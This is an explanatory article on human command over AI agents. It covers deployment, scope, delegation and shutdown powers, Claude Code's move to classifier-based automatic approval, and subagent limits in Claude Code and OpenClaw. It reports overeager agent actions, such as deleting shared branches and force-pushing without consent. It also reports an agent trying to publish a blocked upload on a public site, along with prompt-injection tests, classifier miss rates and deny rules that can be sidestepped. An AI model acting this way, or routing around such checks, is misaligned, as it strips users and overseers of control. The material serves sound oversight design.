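# Human command over AI agents: who decides whether, when and how far they are deployed

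## The difference between approving an action and commanding an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a payment service. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, but an agent built on the same language model can read a mailbox, look something up, fill in a form, submit it, check the result and try again, possibly for hours with nobody watching. Human command over agents is the power to decide whether and when an agent runs, what it can access, whether it may pass work to other agents, and when it stops. A person can approve every step an agent takes without having the power to make any of these decisions.

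Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, compares it with the purchase order and prepares a payment at the bank. The accounts manager then gets a message with the supplier's name, the amount and buttons to approve or reject the payment. She reads every message, and no payment goes out without her approval. But she never decided that the firm should have this agent. The company that sells the accounting software added it in an update, and a colleague in IT switched it on. The same colleague gave it the login to the firm's bank account because that was the quickest way to finish the setup. When invoices pile up at the end of the month, the agent starts other agents to read scans, write to suppliers and correct supplier records. The manager found out about these agents when a supplier replied to one.

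Her yes is an action approval, a yes or no from a person or program to one step that an agent proposes. Nobody offered her the larger power, command authority.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, in this case the firm. An agent can have several principals. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the company's account of how its Claude models should behave, lists three kinds: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Operators can adjust Claude's behaviour within Anthropic's bounds, and users can adjust it within the operators' bounds. If the invoice agent ran on Claude, the accounting software company would probably be the operator and the manager a user, so Anthropic and the software company would have decided much of how the agent behaves before she saw her first payment request.

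A subagent is a helper that an agent starts, and an orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and hands out the parts. A delegation chain runs from a person through one or more agents to the one that finally acts, for instance from someone at the firm through the invoice agent to the subagent that edits supplier records. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation requires transferring responsibility and authority with each part of a task, as well as dividing the task up. The scope of an agent's authority is the set of actions, resources, time and money it may use. Nobody at the furniture maker wrote down the invoice agent's scope, so in practice it covers whatever the bank login allows.

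### Three forms of human oversight

In 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published ethics guidelines. The passage on *Human Agency and Oversight* names three approaches. Human-in-the-loop is the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", which the group says is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Human-on-the-loop is the capability to intervene while the system is being designed and to monitor it in operation. Human-in-command is the capability to oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and "to decide when and how to use the system in any particular situation". The group says this can include deciding not to use the system in a given situation and deciding how much discretion people keep while it runs.

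The accounts manager is in the loop but not in command, since nobody ever asked her whether the firm could do without the agent. An organisation can easily combine the three approaches, although the guidelines list them as if it would pick one. Human-in-command differs in kind from the other two because whoever is in command decides whether anyone is in the loop at all.

The three terms were added late in the drafting. The human oversight requirement in the December 2018 draft by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) used none of them. The requirement was for more or earlier human intervention where a system has a greater impact on society, and for users to be free to depart from its recommendations.

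The term "human-in-command" is older than the expert group's guidelines. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, adopted the opinion *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) on its own initiative on 31 May 2017. The EESC press release used the phrase in its headline, and in it the committee's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, said that command should extend to "if, when and how" AI enters everyday life, including which tasks people hand over to it. The committee was still using the phrase in a position paper, EESC (2019), a few months before the guidelines came out. Muller had in mind a whole society deciding whether it wants machines to perform certain jobs or make medical decisions. The expert group applied the idea to one system in one situation. A firm can act at that level, but the furniture maker skipped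 the question of whether to use the system at all.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) observes that the in-the-loop and on-the-loop models, on which rules such as the EU AI Act typically rely, were developed around systems with identifiable points where a person can step in. An agent instead produces a stream of small actions that may each matter little but can together do severe harm.

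### Four powers

Command authority is too broad to look for as a whole, but it divides fairly naturally into four powers: deployment, scope, delegation and shutdown. Different people may hold these powers, and some organisations will find that nobody holds them.

The deployment power is the power to decide whether an agent runs, and from when. Its holder must know what the task is, how it can go wrong, and whether anyone can undo the damage. Tomašev and colleagues count drafting an email as reversible, and sending one, deleting a database or executing a financial trade as irreversible. On that view, an agent that prepares payments and an agent that sends them need separate decisions, even if the software is the same. The holder also needs enough standing in the organisation to say no, and an alternative to the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes meaningful alternatives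 a condition of oversight, and for the furniture maker the alternative is a clerk who still remembers how to pay an invoice. The holder can usually take days or weeks to decide, because the agent does nothing until it is approved.

The danger is that an agent runs without anyone having authorised it. A useful test is whether the agent has a mandate, which *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes as a record that the principal itself creates by authorising the agent, that gives rise to the agent's actions on the principal's behalf, and that the principal can revoke. The furniture maker has only a ticked box in an administrator's menu, and would have trouble finding the person who authorised software to spend the company's money.

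OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, requires the user and assistant to agree on the scope of the assistant's work, including which sub-goals it may pursue, what it may use or affect along the way (time, money, data, access), and when it must pause for approval. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes limits: flights from San Francisco, three nights near Canary Wharf, use of the user's saved travel account, a maximum of $4,000, and completion within 24 hours. OpenAI wants such limits recorded in a structured form, with fields for permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost, so that software can check and enforce them.

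To set limits like these, a person must know what each credential gives access to, which is often more than the task requires. The invoice agent is instructed to pay suppliers, but its login could be used to empty the account. An instruction restrains the agent only as far as the model follows it, whereas a cap set at the bank applies regardless, so whoever holds the scope power needs access to the bank's settings as well as the agent's. Most of this work comes before the run. Later requests for a wider scope can usually wait a few hours, provided the agent stops at the limit of its existing scope, as OpenAI requires.

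The delegation power covers whether an agent may start subagents or hand work to outside services, and on what terms. OpenAI lists starting subagents, along with hacking and self-modification, among the high-risk activities its models must avoid unless their instructions explicitly authorise them. Subagents must then keep to the same scope and obey the same stop-work requests as the agent that started them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is somewhat stricter and would generally give a new agent only a subset of its parent's permissions. Under Anthropic's rules, a Claude orchestrator has the role of an operator or user for its subagents, and it treats whatever they send back as information rather than instructions it must follow.

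Whoever commands agents has to know how many are running and for whom each one works. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can handle, and ask how many agents one expert can oversee without exhaustion or too many mistakes. They also worry about long chains of delegation. When A passes a task to B and B passes it to C, each may carry out anything that breaks no hard rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top can reach the bottom unchallenged. An agent can also start several subagents faster than a person can read a message about the first, so the person has to set limits in advance, in the software that starts them. A rule might allow no subagents, at most three, or none with access to the bank.

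Whoever holds the power to shut agents down may have to act at once. That person must know that something is wrong, which agents are running, and what they have left half done. They also need the power of revocation, the withdrawal of authority already granted, because a stop button is not enough if a subagent still has the bank login. The time available depends on the harm. For an invoice agent, it runs from the payment order until the bank can no longer recall the money, which takes only seconds with instant transfers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) casts doubt on all such tools because agents act at superhuman speed and scale, kill switches and rollbacks might not work on them, and some of their actions are irreversible.

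OpenAI's partial answer is to require a timer in every scope. When it runs out, the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. The timer will stop an agent that everyone has forgotten, but it doesn't prevent damage before it expires. Anthropic asks Claude to comply when Anthropic genuinely asks it to pause or stop, and to voice any disagreement without resisting. Its reasoning is that doing nothing is rarely harmful. An exception is an agent that stops halfway through a batch of payments, leaving some suppliers unpaid. For such cases, OpenAI suggests that agents back up their state before irreversible steps and document what they have done.

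### Approval without command, and command without approval

The accounts manager arguably has a limited form of command over the agent. If no payment can go out without her approval, she can refuse them all, which would have much the same effect as switching the agent off.

That would be right if every step that matters reached her as a request. Suppose one of the subagents reads a forged email and changes a supplier's account number in the records. Because the change isn't a payment, she isn't asked to approve it. The next day she gets a payment request with a familiar name and a plausible amount, and she approves it, correctly given everything on her screen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* explains that this can happen to careful people because setting a goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction and watching a live stream are different positions with different information.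 Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level step. If the agent has done something irreversible before it asks, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

Her refusals are also weaker than they look. Each one cancels a single payment but leaves the agent, its login and its helpers in place, and she may not be free to keep refusing while suppliers wait for their money. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists wrong assumptions about human oversight, including the belief that human operators have the authority to decide. The EDPS calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that measure her approvals have some value, since she will catch duplicates and absurd amounts as long as she reads the messages properly. However,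 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the current course of agent development wears down people's capacity to do this.

In a second version of this example, the finance director tries the agent on old invoices for a month and then decides to run it. The agent can pay only suppliers on a list that it cannot edit, up to €2,000 an invoice and €20,000 a day, from a separate account that never holds more than a week's payments. It cannot start subagents. It leaves anything outside those limits unpaid for a clerk to deal with. Its login expires at the end of the quarter, and two named people can have the bank cancel it at any hour. Every Friday the director reads a sample of the agent's payments and adjusts the limits. Nobody approves individual payments, but the firm has far more control over this agent than over the one in the first version.

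The director's approach is roughly what Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight. The principal sets rules, constraints, values and conditions for escalation before the agent acts, then inspects the results and revises. Their example is a "Secretary Agent" that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approved each reply, she would be back to deciding every item individually and would lose the time she hoped to save. If she only glanced at overall patterns occasionally, she would miss things she cares about, such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. They trace the idea to Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which a human supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. The more automatic the process, the more of that work moves to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. An article from the Future of Life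 Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, gives the simpler example of a walking robot, whose controller doesn't choose where each foot lands because a person has already decided to leave those choices to the machine.

A weakness of this kind of command is that the limits must cover everything the principal cares about. A human subordinate learns a firm's unwritten priorities through training and conversation, and the boss can ask whether they have understood. Baum and colleagues argue that neither channel is reliable with an agent, so the principal has to write the priorities down beforehand. The director's caps would let through a €1,900 invoice for chairs that arrived broken if nobody had thought to mention broken chairs. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* identifies the same gap between what a principal meant and what the agent took in, and the principal cannot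 look inside the agent to compare. This is the reason for the Friday sample, and it is also why Baum and colleagues think limits set in advance complement intervention during the run rather than replace it.

Approval is therefore still one of the things a person in command can require. The director might require human approval for every new supplier and for nothing else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends something close to this. Because people cannot approve each action once chains of action grow long, it calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Someone has to choose those points and decide when to loosen the requirements, and a person who can only approve or reject actions cannot do either.

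An account of command over a real agent should establish, in order, who held each of the four powers, how they used it, how it weakened, and what, if anything, restored it. A power weakens when its holder never exercises it, loses it to someone else, or acts too slowly. At the furniture maker, an IT colleague held deployment and scope without noticing, the agent alone held delegation, and nobody had arranged for shutdown. The firm would restore command by deciding whether it wants the agent at all, which it has not yet done.

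## How Claude Code moved from human approval to automatic approval

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer describes a task, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer until it finishes or needs help. At the start of 2026, it normally asked for approval before every file change and shell command. By November, a second AI model was deciding most of those requests in new sessions, unless someone had chosen otherwise. By default, users no longer have even the power of approval that the furniture maker's accounts manager had, although they can restore it with a keystroke.

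### Permission modes

A permission mode is a setting that determines which actions an agent may take without asking a person. Anthropic lists six modes in its November 2026 documentation.

| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads project files and runs commands that change nothing |
| acceptEdits | Also edits, moves and deletes files inside the project folder |
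| plan | Researches and writes a plan, but normally edits nothing until the user approves it |
| auto | Does whatever the rules and a second model, the classifier, let through |
| dontAsk | Does only what someone has approved in advance, and refuses the rest |
| bypassPermissions | Does almost everything |

The dontAsk mode is closest to the finance director's arrangement in the furniture example. Permission modes determine only whether Claude Code asks for approval. A sandbox limits the damage a command can do, because the operating system restricts which files and network addresses the command can reach. The two work independently, so a user can let Claude Code run commands with little approval while still restricting what those commands can reach.

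### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the rate was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. The high approval rate for actions doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, and some of the plan rejections must be ordinary requests for a better plan. Still, people seem to give more thought to a plan, which is closer to a decision about scope than a single command is.

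Part of the trouble is that approval prompts can leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of those, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The paper gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises all the code inside the script, which the prompt doesn't display.

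Many people had already turned off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. For these users, an automatic check could add protection where there had been little or none.

People who always click "allow" may not want a program to click it for them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tired user might prefer fewer, clearer questions instead.

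### How auto mode decides an action

In auto mode, Claude Code takes each proposed action through a fixed order, and the first step that applies settles the matter.

Claude Code first checks an action against rules that the user or the organisation has written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule sends it to a person, and an allow rule lets it run. Anthropic has Claude Code check the rules in that order, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. The program enforces the rules regardless of what the model understands. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python command, because they would let the riskiest actions skip the classifier.

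If no rule settles the action, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder. Users can inspect and undo those edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. This allowance doesn't cover edits to some files, including the agent's own configuration. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and requests to start subagents.

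The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent has taken or proposes. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the results of the agent's actions, because a web page or file might contain text planted by an attacker. This means the classifier sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

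The check has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If, and only if, the filter flags an action, the model looks at the same material again, reasons step by step, and decides whether the block should stand. If the block stands, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way.

The classifier is meant to stop actions like those in Anthropic's incident log. A user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository, and the agent also tried to delete branches on the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic calls such actions overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but does something the user would not have approved.

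### What the classifier misses

Anthropic first measured how often the classifier wrongly blocks harmless actions. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the reasoning stage reduced this to 0.4%.

The reasoning stage also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The fast filter missed 6.6% of them and the full pipeline missed 17%, about nine actions. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data out, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. The company accepted the higher miss rates because a classifier that interrupted constantly would bring back the problem it was meant to solve.

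Nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between roughly 9% and 30%. The figures also come from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the November 2026 documentation, the usual model is now Sonnet 5, so the current rate may be different.

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly counted something in the conversation as consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review), the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases, it extended a user's earlier approval of a similar action to a new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

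Human assistants also mistake approval of a task for approval of every effect of every way of doing it. The classifier has to infer where the approval ends. Under Anthropic's current written rules, "You can force-push" authorizes nothing unless the user also names the branch, and an approval normally covers one action. Ambiguity remains a weakness of automated permission systems in general. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an outside benchmark, AmPermBench, in which such systems missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

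Anthropic described auto mode as a large improvement for users who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who had carefully approved each action.

### The change of default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in the week of 23 March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, only Team customers could use it at launch, and developers had to switch it on. Anthropic extended it to the Pro plan in May. In early July, Anthropic renamed the mode in which Claude Code asks about each action from "default" to "Manual", according to the release notes for *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*.

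On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in, though the company planned to move them too. By the time the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) checked the program on 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Unattended runs and sessions configured for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still started in Manual. Anthropic also said on 22 October that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default on those plans the following week.

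In its August announcement, Anthropic reported that human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Anthropic had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect, and the vendor recorded each tester's answer.

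The testers refused the command in 143 cases, and auto mode blocked it in 937. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode let through, so adding this kind of human review to auto mode would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

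This is good evidence that routine prompts protect poorly against a rare dangerous command. It's weaker evidence about a programmer protecting her own company's database, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and the dangerous command came in the middle of work they were paid to finish. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes, so the difference could partly reflect who used each mode and for what. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded them.

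Outside firms tested the classifier against attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier, after which its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, hid hostile instructions in material that agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Even with all permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so most of the resistance in that test came from the models rather than the classifier.

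Other companies have also moved toward automatic approval. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Cursor's code editor both have an "Auto-review" mode. Cursor reported that only about 7% of chats in its mode interrupted the user at all.

### What the user, the administrator and Anthropic can switch on or off

Users can return to Manual mode during a session by pressing Shift+Tab, or set it as the default for later sessions. They can also write rules and tell the classifier which company servers to trust. Unless their organisation forbids it, they can choose bypassPermissions when they start a session, which turns off both the prompts and the classifier.

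An organisation's administrator can use managed settings, which override user and project settings, to fix the starting mode, forbid auto mode or bypassPermissions, and ban particular actions outright. Forbidding auto mode also revokes it in sessions already using it, which leave it as soon as the setting reaches them. Since 31 October, according to Anthropic's (2026) changelog, settings that Team and Enterprise sessions fetch from Anthropic's servers apply without an approval prompt.

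The classifier accepts both fixed bans and "soft" block rules, and a developer's personal exception can override an organisation's soft rule. Anthropic warns that this combination of organisation and developer rules is "additive, not a hard policy boundary". An administrator who mistakenly lists a production rule as soft may believe that the organisation has forbidden something that any developer can permit.

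Anthropic sets the defaults for users who have not chosen their own settings. It also writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions and sets the number of blocked actions that triggers a fallback to human approval, which customers cannot change. It can turn auto mode off from its own servers, and new sessions then start in Manual mode. In many sessions, those servers now also review the actions, and Claude Code blocks any action for which the server returns no verdict.

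All three can therefore withdraw automatic approval, but only Anthropic could make it the default for everyone. People who had pinned another default kept it. Others got a notice at the start of a session and were switched to automatic approval if they did nothing. They still decide whether to start Claude Code and what to ask of it, but how far it could go before a person heard about it changed without their decision. The furniture maker similarly got its invoice agent in a software update.

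A mod, an extension whose code runs inside Claude Code, can approve actions if it handles permission checks. If a user has neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, such a mod can even approve an action that the user's own deny rule forbids. Since 9 November, mods that Claude itself writes have turned on in auto mode without a person having to approve them. The classifier still reviews what Claude writes to the mod folder, because that folder is a protected location.

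### Lost limits and unattended runs

Users can also set limits by stating them. If someone tells Claude "don't push", meaning don't send changes to the shared repository, the classifier blocks pushes until that person lifts the restriction, even if Claude judges that a condition for lifting it has been met.

But Claude Code doesn't store such a limit as a rule. The classifier rereads it in the conversation each time it checks an action. When a conversation grows long, Claude Code summarizes the earlier part to save space. If the summary leaves out the user's sentence, the limit is lost, even though nobody revoked it and the user may believe it still applies. This can happen in long sessions, which people are also the least likely to watch throughout.

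Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. But such a rule can block less than it appears to, because it matches the text of a command. For example, a rule against commands that begin with "git push" does not catch the same command with an option between "git" and "push". A limit enforced outside the agent is firmer, such as a sandbox or a repository that rejects changes to its main branch.

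If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. In an unattended run, which a script can start, there may be no one to ask. Anthropic originally had Claude Code end such a run at that limit, which it described as a backstop against an agent that kept pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. According to the November 2026 documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

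Without the change, one false alarm repeated three times could end a night's work. But the change also gives an agent more attempts at a dangerous goal. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because the classifier will tend to block the same action again. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. Anthropic reports that in its own offices, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it.

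Unattended runs now start in Manual mode by default, and any action that would need a person's approval is then refused. Anyone who chooses auto mode for such a run has to arrange separately for it to shut down, perhaps with a time limit in the script that starts it.

### Whether reliance on agents weakens oversight

Anthropic responded to inattentive reviewers by relieving them of most of the reviewing. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the way companies build and deploy agents causes this inattention. Users must pursue their own task while judging the agent's steps and keeping track of its plan, current state and earlier actions. The material arrives faster than they can read it, so they rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because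 it passes its tests.

Over time, they argue, she also loses the skill she would need to notice a mistake. They take this from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. Training could make matters worse if developers count a quick approval as a success, because agents may then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries.

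The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits the argument about attention. It cannot show a loss of skill, which would take months rather than one session. For evidence of skill loss, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi rely largely on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts and early studies of chatbot use, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs authority to act.

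Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would keep human reviewers but change how they work. Developers could ask users to record their own view before seeing the agent's, or group related actions so that people can review them together. Employers could require breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the underlying task without AI. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, which is nearly what Anthropic did to its testers. Anthropic took its testers' failures as a reason to hand approval to a classifier, whereas Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would use a missed error to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They don't want people to approve everything either, and recommend letting agents take some actions freely so that reviewers can focus on those that need human judgment.

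Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the best evidence that human oversight has not simply declined. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping). Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something needs correcting.

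The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures more sceptically, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions should also rise somewhat when users stop approving each step, because they can no longer redirect the agent at the approval prompt. Users mostly interrupted to steer the work. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These counts do not show whether users stopped the dangerous actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that it is also unclear whether developers who grant agents more autonomy approve actions more carefully.

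The study therefore answers the position paper only in part, because experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention, but their skill at catching a serious error may still have declined. Anthropic found another safeguard in the agent's own pauses. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Auto mode now encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for such questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. The study's data also end in early 2026, when Manual was still the default. Its experienced users had started with a product that asked them about each action, whereas someone who started using Claude Code after 14 August may never have reviewed its actions one by one.

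## How limits work when agents start other agents

Claude Code can hand part of its task to a subagent, which can pass part of that to another subagent. An agent writes the instructions at each step, so the person who set the original task may never see what most of the subagents are doing. People therefore control delegation mostly in advance, by limiting which agents may start subagents, what those subagents may do and how many can run.

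OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as Slack and Telegram. It lets subagents nest more deeply than Claude Code does, but allows fewer to run at once. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, as of November 2026, and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, as of September 2026.

| | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
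|---|---|---|
| Levels of subagents by default | 3 | 5 |
| Running at once by default | 20 per session | 8 overall, with at most 5 active children per agent |
| Total over time | No limit | No limit documented |
| Where a person sees them | A tree below the prompt | A list command in the chat |
| How a person stops them | From the tree or the task list | A stop command that also reaches lower levels |

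### Who may start a subagent and what it may do

Claude normally decides when to delegate. Each kind of subagent has a short description, and Claude picks one that fits the work, although a user can also ask for one by name. A user can block all subagents, or just one kind, with a deny rule. Anyone who writes a subagent's definition can also leave out the tool for starting others, so that a code reviewer, for instance, cannot start subagents of its own. Only the agent running the main session can be restricted to a list of the kinds of subagent it may start, because Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's definition.

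A new subagent usually receives a message from the orchestrator and, in most cases, the project's standing instructions, but it doesn't see what the user typed. If the user said "don't push" an hour earlier, the subagent may not get that instruction unless the orchestrator passes it on. Most subagents can't ask the user either, because Claude Code withholds the tool for asking questions. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation and the same tools.

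If the main conversation is in auto, acceptEdits or bypassPermissions mode, every subagent runs in the same mode, whatever its definition specifies. In Manual mode, a subagent's definition can set any looser mode except bypassPermissions. A subagent could therefore edit files without asking, even when the user approves every edit in the main conversation. A definition can also connect a subagent to outside tools that the main conversation lacks.

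This departs from the advice in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* that a new agent should generally get only a subset of its parent's permissions. The departure can be reasonable, since a subagent that tests a website needs a browser and the orchestrator may not. But a person has to read a subagent's definition to know what it can do, because they can't infer this from what the main conversation can do.

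Approving a subagent's request can also widen what the main conversation may do. When a background subagent in Claude Code needs permission, a prompt naming the subagent appears in the main session. (Until 22 June, according to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code refused such requests.) Anthropic notes that if the user grants the permission for the rest of the session, it also applies to the main conversation. A user who meant to allow one kind of command for one subagent has then allowed it for all of them.

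In OpenClaw, a subagent starts with a copy of the tool permissions that applied to whoever made the request. If the owner later tightens that person's permissions, a running subagent can keep the old copy. Changes to the global and sandbox rules still apply to it, so the owner has to change one of those to revoke a tool from a running subagent. If the owner lowers the depth limit, running subagents at or beyond the new limit lose the tools for starting others. OpenClaw does not yet support fully separate logins for each agent, so subagents can fall back on shared ones.

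### Three checks on a subagent's work

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that approves actions also reviews a subagent's work before it starts, while it runs and when it returns its result.

The first check happens when Claude delegates a task. Suppose a user says "clean up old branches", and Claude starts a subagent with the instruction "delete these twelve branches on the shared server". In the subagent's conversation, that instruction appears where the user's message would be. Because it names both the action and the target, a classifier checking only that conversation would treat it as a clear request from the user and allow the deletion. Anthropic therefore has the classifier compare the task with the user's own words before the subagent starts. If the task goes beyond what the user asked for, the classifier can block the subagent from starting.

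Anthropic described this check in March 2026, but on 15 June it announced in its changelog that the classifier now reviewed subagents before they started. Until then, according to the entry, a subagent could request a forbidden action without any check. Anthropic didn't explain in the entry what the earlier check had missed. The fix came five days after subagents became able to start their own subagents.

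The first check may also weaken with each level of nesting. Anthropic describes subagents as running the same checks recursively. If the classifier at each level receives only what that level's agent sees, it compares a third-level task with the instruction a second-level agent received, rather than with the user's words. Small departures could then add up, even if each one is reasonable given the instruction above it. Tomašev and colleagues raised the same concern about long chains of delegation.

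While a subagent is running, Claude Code checks each of its actions with the same rules and classifier it uses for the main conversation, according to Anthropic. The subagent's definition cannot loosen these checks because, while auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores any permission mode the definition specifies.

The last check comes when the subagent finishes. A subagent with a harmless task may have followed instructions planted in a web page, so the classifier reviews the subagent's report and actions before the orchestrator reads the report. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report but puts a security warning at the top. If the classifier is unavailable, the orchestrator receives the report with a note to verify the work before relying on it.

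If a suspect report were withheld, the orchestrator would not know what the subagent had changed and might start the same work again. But the warning delivered with the report goes to another agent, which decides how seriously to take it. By then the subagent has taken all its actions. The warning cannot undo them, and only the first two checks could have stopped them.

Claude Code also tries to keep agents from passing off their own words as the user's. Otherwise, a subagent might report that the user had agreed to something, and the orchestrator might believe it. Claude Code labels each returned report as a subagent's output and states that any approval claimed in it carries no authority from the user. According to Anthropic, no message from one agent to another can answer a pending permission prompt or change a subagent's permission settings.

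OpenClaw's guides to subagents describe no comparable review of a subagent's work and rely on tool permissions, sandboxes and numerical limits.

### How the defaults changed during 2026

Both products ended up allowing more nesting than at the start of the year, but Claude Code's limits went down as well as up. Anthropic's changelog records five changes in just over eight weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Change in Claude Code |
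|---|---|
| 10 June | Subagents can start their own subagents, up to five levels deep |
| 17 July | A session can start at most 200 subagents by default |
| 21 July | At most 20 can run at once by default, and nesting is off unless someone turns it on |
| 24 July | Nesting is on again, up to three levels |
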